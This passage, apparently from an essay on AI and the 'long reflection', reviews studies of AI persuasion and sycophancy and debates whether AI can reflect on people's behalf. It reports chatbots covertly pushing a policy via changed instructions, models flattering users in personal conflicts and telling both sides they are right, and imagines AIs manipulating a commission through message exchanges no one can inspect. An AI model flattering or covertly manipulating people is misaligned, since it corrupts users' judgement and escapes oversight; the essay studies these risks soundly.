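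The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the payment mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. That doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The researchers estimate that people who did receive the covert arguments, such as a passing remark in a chat about household bills, moved only about a fifth as far as those who discussed the policy openly.

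This is reassuring about secret campaigns on a single issue, at least when a company only changes a chatbot's instructions, but less so about philosophical advice. A commission that asks an AI whether to create 100 billion barely happy lives has started the conversation itself and will probably continue it for weeks, so it is more like the people whose opinion moved by 21 points. The persuasion worked on those people even though they recognised it. They rated the chatbot as much more biased and more intent on persuading them than people who had chatted about autumn did.

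### Flattery on moral questions

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them too much. Much of their evidence comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts by people whom the forum's readers had judged to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of cases.

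They also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the flattering AI became about 25 percent surer that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In all three of the researchers' experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. Companies that want to keep their customers therefore have a reason not to make their AIs less flattering.

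Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested something close to the worry that AI would give different users different answers. They gave four models 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each person's side, and asked for a one-word verdict. The table shows how often both people got a verdict of not at fault from the same model.

| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
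|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Some quarrels are nobody's fault, but readers had blamed one side in each of these. The researchers collected the app results in April and May 2026, and companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The gap between the columns may matter for longer, because most researchers test models through the developer interface, while most of the public uses the apps.

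Models also judge people more harshly when they aren't talking to them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) includes a story whose narrator, a juror, recognised the defendant as a bully from college, said nothing and pushed the jury to convict. When asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called this highly unethical. It was milder when the same text arrived as a user's own message, and milder still when the researchers added that the user had been feeling sad. Across seven models, 28 to 46 percent of critical judgements disappeared when the model was addressing the person who had done the deed. The models often avoided taking a position instead of openly agreeing.

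People's taste for praise may not be the only cause of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces flattery through the training of several models. When readers had blamed a person, one small model, SmolLM3, affirmed that person's outlook about 5 percent of the time before it was trained on example answers and 62 percent of the time afterwards. By the end of training, which included a stage based on preferences between answers, the rate had fallen to 53 percent. In that model, at least, most of the flattery came from the examples, so developers could not have removed it just by choosing stricter raters.

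### How long a change of mind lasts

Most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. If persuasion on moral questions wears off the same way, people would mostly return to their earlier views. But a commission might vote the day after its members talked to an AI, and if it approved a settlement of 100 billion people, the settlement would still exist after the commission's members changed their minds.

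Some evidence suggests that chatbots can change people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an underqualified relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. The high ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from about 3.2 to 4.4, and neither had returned to its starting point two weeks later.

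This is weak evidence about deep moral beliefs. Only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, which would produce a similar result, although Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out. They infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, but that is an indirect test.

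Researchers often treat two weeks as long enough to show lasting change. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), an experiment with 20 moral dilemmas, retests people alone after two weeks to distinguish a real change of view from short-lived compliance. But the five-to-ten-month results on political opinions suggest that much of an effect can fade later. Nobody has followed people as they take moral advice from the same AI for years, the situation that matters most for a long reflection.

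AI might also change how firmly people hold a view without changing the view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to weaken people's political opinions reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, while conversations designed to strengthen them had no such effect. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people surer of themselves in personal quarrels. This could be because being right in a quarrel matters more to people's self-image than being right about a political issue such as housing policy. Moral theories probably fall between the two, since many people build their lives around one and others have never thought about them.

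None of these experiments can distinguish corruption from learning, because a good argument would also change people's ratings. But the results on basic income give some reason for suspicion. The open conversation turned supporters against the policy and opponents towards it, so its effect depended heavily on which side the chatbot argued. Some of those people may have learned something from hearing the other side for the first time, but an adviser that can move people in either direction still has to decide which way to move them.

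### Why the question of manipulation can't wait

Carlsmith plans to leave philosophy for later, but he makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks people would, on reflection, care a great deal about whether AI was manipulating them, and that systematic manipulation would be an existential catastrophe. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it's less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. Highly capable AI would face unclear cases constantly, since it could predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. It often couldn't ask people for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated for them to understand, there might be no time, or the way it asked might determine the answer.

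The population decision shows how this could happen. Suppose a commission of 20 people must approve the 100 billion lives by a majority, and the AI adviser has to explain both the total view and the critical-level view. Everything it says will be true in either order, but it can predict that 12 members will vote yes if it explains the total view first, and only 8 if it explains the critical-level view first. The example isn't far-fetched, since the order of two trolley questions changed professional philosophers' answers.

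A human adviser would also have to choose an order, but would not know how it would affect the vote. The AI does know, so it can't choose an order without knowing which result it favours. It could toss a coin, but then whether 100 billion people exist would depend on the toss. It could give half the members each version, but it would foresee that this would produce about 10 votes for the plan, one short of a majority. If it asks the members which view they want to hear first, it has to describe the choice, and it may be able to predict how each description will influence them.

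A simple definition of manipulation doesn't settle whether choosing either order is manipulative. If manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning, neither order counts, because both give the members arguments to think about. If it means influencing people in ways they would object to if they knew, members who liked the result might not object, while the others might. The AI would probably do best to tell the commission about the effect and let the members argue until the order no longer matters. This works here because the problem is easy to explain and the members have time.

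Carlsmith also imagines a superintelligence judging whether a person's interaction with a million bots, through some very complex data structure, is manipulative. In the commission's case, the members' personal AIs might exchange millions of messages to find a compromise that all 20 members would accept. The members would see only one page at the end. They couldn't tell whether the AIs had found a real agreement or manipulated them into one, and any summary of the messages would come from the same systems. The AIs would have to rely on their own understanding of manipulation, so developers would need to make sure beforehand that this understanding was good.

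Current evidence supports only part of this argument. In text, AI already persuades people better than experts do, but apparently by giving them more claims rather than by predicting each person's reactions in detail. Courts also punish fraud without a complete theory of honest dealing, which gives developers a reason to prohibit the clear cases now. The comparison is limited, though, because courts rely on judges who can understand what the accused did.

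### Protections and their gaps

Shah's plan to have a corrigible AI protect its overseers' values depends on those overseers being cautious. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he added that he hoped these overseers would hold most of the power. Ordinary users might then damage their own values, but governance would stop them from seriously harming everyone else.

Dai replied that people can want to be careful without knowing how. The experiments on flattery support him, because participants preferred and trusted the AI that made their judgement worse. Overseers who chose an AI adviser for seeming thoughtful could easily make the same mistake. They would do better to choose it by tests that don't depend on how satisfied they feel.

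Dai saw two technical approaches as more promising. In one, people would solve metaphilosophy well enough for AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The AI could then refuse to use an argument that worked only because of a human weakness. But nobody has the theory this requires, and it would not fully solve the commission's problem, in which the effect of good arguments depends on their order.

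His other approach is to have an AI guided by idealised humans undo the damage later, possibly through superhuman persuasion. But the repair could feel exactly like the corruption. Someone who had come to care about digital minds after years of conversation with an AI might see an attempt to reverse this as an attack on their values. The AI would have to determine whether they had been misled or had learned something, and people disagree about that even when looking back on ordinary moral change.

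Simpler tools could help sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues used a program that picked out factual claims and checked them by searching the web. A similar program could warn readers about false claims during a conversation, but it would not catch a misleading selection of true claims, and it could not check a moral premise. Labels seem to achieve even less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label.

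The limits on speed and length in the debating experiment reduced the AI's influence by about 4 points, but they also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. People were less persuaded partly because they were less informed.

Independent auditors could also question AI advisers regularly. Velez and colleagues suggest sending a chatbot the same prompts over time to see whether its answers become more political, which could reveal a secret change in its instructions. Auditors could adapt Klem and Peters's test by asking about the 100 billion lives first as a supporter of the total view and then as a supporter of the critical-level view. If the adviser told both that they were right, it would be flattering at least one of them, and auditors could detect this without knowing which theory is correct. They would have to test the product that people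 use, including whatever it remembers about them. Even then, an adviser would pass both tests if the company had given it a consistent bias from the start.

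## Whether anyone can reflect on another's behalf

Even an unbiased adviser might be unable to do people's moral thinking for them. Adelstein argues in *For A Deep Reflection* that AI could greatly shorten a long reflection. This assumes that AI can find out what people would conclude if they did the thinking themselves, and that they would then have good reason to accept the result.

Idealised values are what a person would value with better information, more thought or other specified improvements. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out for Fred that he would choose B if he knew the facts. The question is how far this kind of help can extend.

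### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

The third condition separates idealised values from present desires more than the others do. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It would conclude that his idealised self would reject the murder. The fourth condition is there because people form their values partly by living and arguing with others, so a model of someone thinking alone would leave out much of what shapes those values.

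In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act only to the extent that most people alive now would want the same thing under those conditions. He recommends this only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align AI with a complicated goal.

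One way to carry out such a plan is to simulate the deliberation. AI would build a model of each person's mind, give the models accurate information, let them argue with one another, and record their conclusions. If the models ran a million times as fast as human brains, they could do 1,000 years of thinking in about nine hours.

Yudkowsky did not expect the results to be equally useful on every subject. He suggested three measures of how far to trust them:

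- **Spread** is how unpredictable a person's conclusion is.
- **Muddle** is how much their wishes contradict one another. For example, someone might not want a banana if they got one, but complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

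He thought that as people's future selves grew more distant, their recommendations to do something should lose weight much faster than their warnings against it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. That is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. Later in the essay, he doubted that rules like this belonged in the AI's first program, because they could make a bad initial design harder to replace.

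Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep the options open and wait when the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet. His proposal would therefore leave some of the reflection to people, however fast the AI was.

### What the proposal leaves open

Programmers would have to write the first version of the procedure, and Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The first version could then work out which procedure humanity would prefer and replace itself with that one. But different first versions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standards. Yudkowsky was willing to accept this as long as they all produced a good place to live.

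Yudkowsky also left open whether anyone should check the outcome before the AI acted on it. A "Last Judge", chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, could approve or reject the predicted future. But he imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Most abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led to that. A judge like them might veto a better world because it was unfamiliar. Without a judge, a mistake in the program could take effect before anyone saw it.

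### Learning and becoming

In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges argues that people who expect to finish reflecting in months are confusing two kinds of reflection, learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about facts, such as how many people a planet could support. Becoming means changing one's values and how one makes decisions.

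AI could speed up learning enormously. People would still need time to understand its findings, but they could rely on them immediately, as they already rely on experts. Torges expects this reliance to become normal, because the systems would keep being right and people who relied on them early would do better than those who didn't.

He thinks AI can do much less of the becoming. Suppose an AI simulates his future many times and gives him one of these reports:

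- After more reflection, he would want to produce as much as possible of a particular crystalline structure.
- After more meditation, he would see the world as perfect and have no wish to change it.
- If he became a more whole person, he would realise that his desire for revenge was keeping him from living well.
- If he thought more deeply, he would see a moral truth that required replacing everything he loves with supercomputers running quadrillions of extremely happy beings.

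Even if the report is accurate, hearing it doesn't make him value the crystals or stop wanting revenge. To acquire the new values, he would have to go through the experiences and choices that lead to them. Torges thinks there is no shortcut, and that the process happens over a human lifetime, or perhaps over generations.

This is convincing for the crystals, but less so for revenge. Someone who already suspects that revenge is making them miserable might start to let go of it on hearing the report, especially if the AI explained how the change would come about. Yudkowsky's measure of distance helps explain the difference, because a report can have more effect when the new value is closer to something the person already cares about. There is also evidence that quick changes of mind often don't last. In the debating experiment, most of AI's effect on political opinions had disappeared months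 later.

### Different routes to different values

An AI would also have to decide how its simulated people should reflect. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* pointed out that even someone with perfect memory and enormous intelligence has to learn things in some order. A person who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may understand both differently from someone who reads them in the reverse order.

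Population ethics provides a simple example. The argument based on Parfit's work uses three plausible principles to conclude that 100 billion lives at a welfare of 0.5 are better than 10 billion at a welfare of 3. Suppose a simulated person encounters those principles one at a time, along with a fourth claim, that the larger population is not better. Any three of these claims are compatible, but all four are not. If the person always keeps the beliefs they already have and rejects the first new claim that conflicts with them, they will reject whichever claim comes last. The claims can arrive in 24 different orders, and each claim comes last in six of them. If an AI ran one copy of the person for each order, every copy would end up with consistent views, but they would split into four groups of six. One group would decide that the larger population is better, and each of the others would decide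 that it is not and reject a different principle.

Real people don't reason this crudely. A better procedure would let the copies go back and weigh all four claims together, so that the order no longer mattered. But someone would have to decide how much weight to give general principles and judgements about particular cases. More facts wouldn't settle this, because two copies could know everything about how the 100 billion live and still weigh the claims differently. The AI could ask which weights the person would choose after ideal reflection, but to find out, it would already need a procedure for ideal reflection.

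Torges takes from Carlsmith the view that no procedure has special authority, so people face choices at every level. Averaging the results of several procedures doesn't avoid this, because someone has to choose how to average them. Torges adds that even if every procedure gave the same answer, that would show only what he would eventually conclude. He would still have to decide whether to treat that future self as an authority now.

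The disagreement may be limited in practice. Most reasonable procedures would probably reject slavery, and none of the 24 copies has any reason to want the settlers to suffer. AI might therefore tell people what almost every version of themselves would regret, even if it couldn't tell them which of several good futures to choose. This fits Yudkowsky's idea of giving more weight to warnings than to recommendations. Such warnings would not help a commission decide between the two populations, because the copies disagree about that choice.

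### Whether values are like prime factors

The same commenter argued that a reflection process someone endorses can still miss their true values, and compared reflection to finding the prime factors of a number more than 600 digits long. The person quickly finds the factors 2 and 7, then searches for a hundred years without finding another. They conclude that the rest of the number is prime, but a friend shows them a factor they missed. The friend then hypnotises them, and they wake up believing that the number is 2 × 2. They trusted their method throughout, but it failed first because they lacked information and then because someone interfered with their thinking.

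The hypnosis comparison shows that endorsing a process doesn't make it reliable. Another participant replied that a number's factors are the same however anyone looks for them, so anybody can multiply 2 by 2 and see that the hypnosis produced the wrong answer. But if values come from people's own attitudes and not from independent facts, the result of a person's reflection may define the right answer for them, with nothing else to check it against. The participant still found the comparison somewhat persuasive, because they didn't know which process they would endorse, and choosing one seemed partly like discovering who they were.

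A third participant doubted that people have "true values" that cover every situation, and argued that in unfamiliar circumstances people construct new values by extending their old ones, often in more than one possible way. The original commenter accepted that several ways could be legitimate, but thought that some, such as joining a cult, were not.

If questions about values have answers that don't depend on how people reflect, an AI that finds an answer and can show that it is right has settled the question for everyone, just as it would by factoring a number. If they don't, two ways of reflecting can lead to different values and each be correct for the people who use it, so an AI that chooses how people reflect is also choosing their values.

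### Predictions that people can hear

AI might skip the ideal procedures and predict what a person will actually choose. Torges argues that this wouldn't help the person reflect either, because hearing the prediction could change the choice. To be accurate, the prediction has to stay true after the person hears it. The table applies his argument to four members of a commission who have to vote on the settlement of 100 billion people.

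| Member | Vote if told nothing | Vote if told "you will approve" | Vote if told "you will reject" | Predictions that stay true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Approve | Approve | Approve | "Approve" |
| Ben | Reject | Approve | Approve | "Approve" |
| Carla | Approve | Reject | Approve | None |
| David | Approve | Approve | Reject | Both |

Ana would have approved anyway, so the prediction doesn't help her decide. Ben approves only because he heard a prediction, so it influenced him without giving him a reason. Carla does the opposite of whatever the AI predicts, so any prediction it gives her about her vote will be false. David will do whatever the AI predicts, so the AI makes his choice when it chooses a prediction. He could tell it how to choose, but then he would have to make the choice himself.

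Torges's argument is sound for predictions of actual choices, but it doesn't cover every useful report. An AI could tell Ana how she would vote after ten more years of thought. That report can be true whether or not she hears it, because it describes something she may never do. If she learns that her view wouldn't change, she may reasonably stop reflecting, and if she learns that it would reverse, she has a reason to ask what she is missing. For reports like these, Torges has to rely on his other argument, that knowing the outcome of reflection doesn't give a person the values they would reach by reflecting.

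### Choosing to become someone else

Torges connects that argument with the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. Villiger's *Transformative Experience* reviews the debate that Paul's 2014 book started. According to Villiger, Paul thinks a new experience can transform someone in two ways, by teaching them something they could not have learned otherwise and by radically changing their point of view.

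Becoming a parent is a standard example. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, parents can't tell someone without children what being a parent will be like for that person. People facing such a choice can't simply compare how good each option would be for them, because they don't know what the experience will be like and because it will change what they care about.

Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, also imagines Dracula offering to turn someone into a vampire. Dracula's followers have already told the person that the choice is easy, but they are judging the change by values they acquired through it. If an AI simulates a person for 1,000 years and the simulated version says it is delighted with its new values, its testimony has the same weakness. It shows that the change would satisfy the person who came out of it, but not that the person deciding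 now has reason to want it.

Torges thinks better simulations would not remove the problem. A description of the new outlook would not change the person, and anything that gave them the outlook would already have transformed them. He adds that the simulated person may be someone else entirely, in which case deferring to them would be like asking a friend to make all one's decisions.

Deep change can also happen gradually, without a leap like Dracula's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, where early steps such as smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee with them don't transform anyone. This suggests a gentler role for AI, in which it helps people take small steps and they judge each one before taking the next. Torges would welcome that kind of help, and compares the AI's role to that of a mentor, coach, friend or artist.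 But small steps protect people only partly, because someone could also join a cult gradually, through evenings they enjoyed.

### How the answer depends on metaethics

Whether AI can do the important part of reflection depends largely on what moral claims are about. The table sets out four possibilities.

| If this view is right | AI could find out | People would still have to |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them will want to act on them | The moral facts | Understand them |
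| There are moral facts, but people can grasp them without caring enough to act | The moral facts | Care about them, or agree to act on them anyway |
| There are no moral facts, but there is one correct way to idealise each person's values | What each person's idealised self would want | Come to care about it, or agree to act on it anyway |
| There are no moral facts, and no way of idealising values has special authority | Where each procedure would lead | Choose among the procedures and their results |

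Torges thinks learning alone would be enough only if moral facts exist and grasping them is overwhelmingly motivating. Similarly, Yudkowsky held that if some moral argument would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind, his procedure would find it. But he thought such an argument was unlikely to exist, and expected that people would have to reach the answer by "making the decision".

Moral realism has wide support among philosophers, but most versions leave some work for people to do. An AI might prove that the settlement of 100 billion is the better choice, but the commission might find that conclusion too repugnant to approve. Torges says the commission's members would have to want to overcome that reaction, and they might not.

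This objection is weaker if only the outcome matters. If the settlement really is better, it will be good for the people who live there even if the commissioners never come to care about it. The commissioners only have to approve it, just as someone can obey a good law without agreeing with it. On a realist view, then, the remaining difficulty may be getting people to cooperate, which could take much less time than changing their values. A realist who thinks people should also understand and choose the good for themselves would still want them to do the slower work of changing their values.

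If there are no moral facts, the process of reflection matters more, because going through it may be part of what makes the resulting values a person's own. But anti-realists can also care more about a result than about the experience of reaching it. Someone might want above all to be rid of a prejudice and not care whether they lose it through ten years of thought or one good conversation. Torges's argument gives them no reason to choose the slower method if both would work.

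### Deferring to someone wiser

Torges concludes that people could finish the reflection in months only by handing nearly all of it to AI. He expects to have good reason to do that for learning. For becoming, it would mean people giving up control of the future to versions of themselves that had reflected for thousands of years, and he expects those versions to seem extremely alien. People alive now would then have to live in a world built for values they don't share.

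His argument doesn't imply a 10,000-year reflection. If becoming takes a human lifetime, people might need about fifty years, and several generations might need one or two centuries. AI could meanwhile do the learning and help people with becoming. But in the speed-up formula, those years would count as work at human speed, which faster AI could not shorten.

The best reply to Torges is that people already defer to those they consider wiser, and many would endorse this on reflection. A gambler who trusts his sister's judgement about money more than his own may ask her to control his bank account, without first having to acquire her self-control. A person's present values can also include the wish to follow a wiser version of themselves. Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so an AI that kept him from killing Steve would serve a value he already has.

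People also shape the values of others who can't yet do it for themselves. Yudkowsky suspects that an AI that extrapolated only what was already in a six-month-old baby's mind could turn the baby into something not recognisably human, because the expectation that babies will grow into people comes from their genes and parents and isn't yet in their own minds. Every adult's values therefore began partly with choices that somebody else made, so it would be strange to treat any outside influence as a loss of authorship.

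Torges answers that a person who hands over a decision still has to choose which AI to trust. One AI might follow the moral facts, another the values the person would have after reflection, and a third the values they have now. This is true, but choosing an adviser can be much quicker than doing the adviser's work, just as a patient can choose a surgeon in an afternoon without spending ten years learning surgery.

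The comparison works best when people can check the adviser's record. Surgeons have survival rates, and the gambler can see whether his savings are growing. If an adviser changes people's values, they will judge its record by the values it gave them, as Dracula's followers do. Torges suggests judging such an adviser by how it influences people and by the quality of their relationship with it. He accepts that people who asked an auditor to examine the AI would then have to decide whether to trust the audit.

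Yudkowsky, who was much more willing to rely on extrapolated values, also wanted some link to what people care about now. He could imagine turning the world over to wishes he found incomprehensible, but only for "a comprehensible reason". The gambler has such a reason, since he knows what he wants his sister to protect him from. The commission might have one if the AI could show that nearly every way of reflecting led its members to the same answer. But if half of the simulated members supported the settlement and half opposed it, deferring to them would leave the commission with the same divided vote. It would also be deciding for 100 billion people who had not chosen any adviser.
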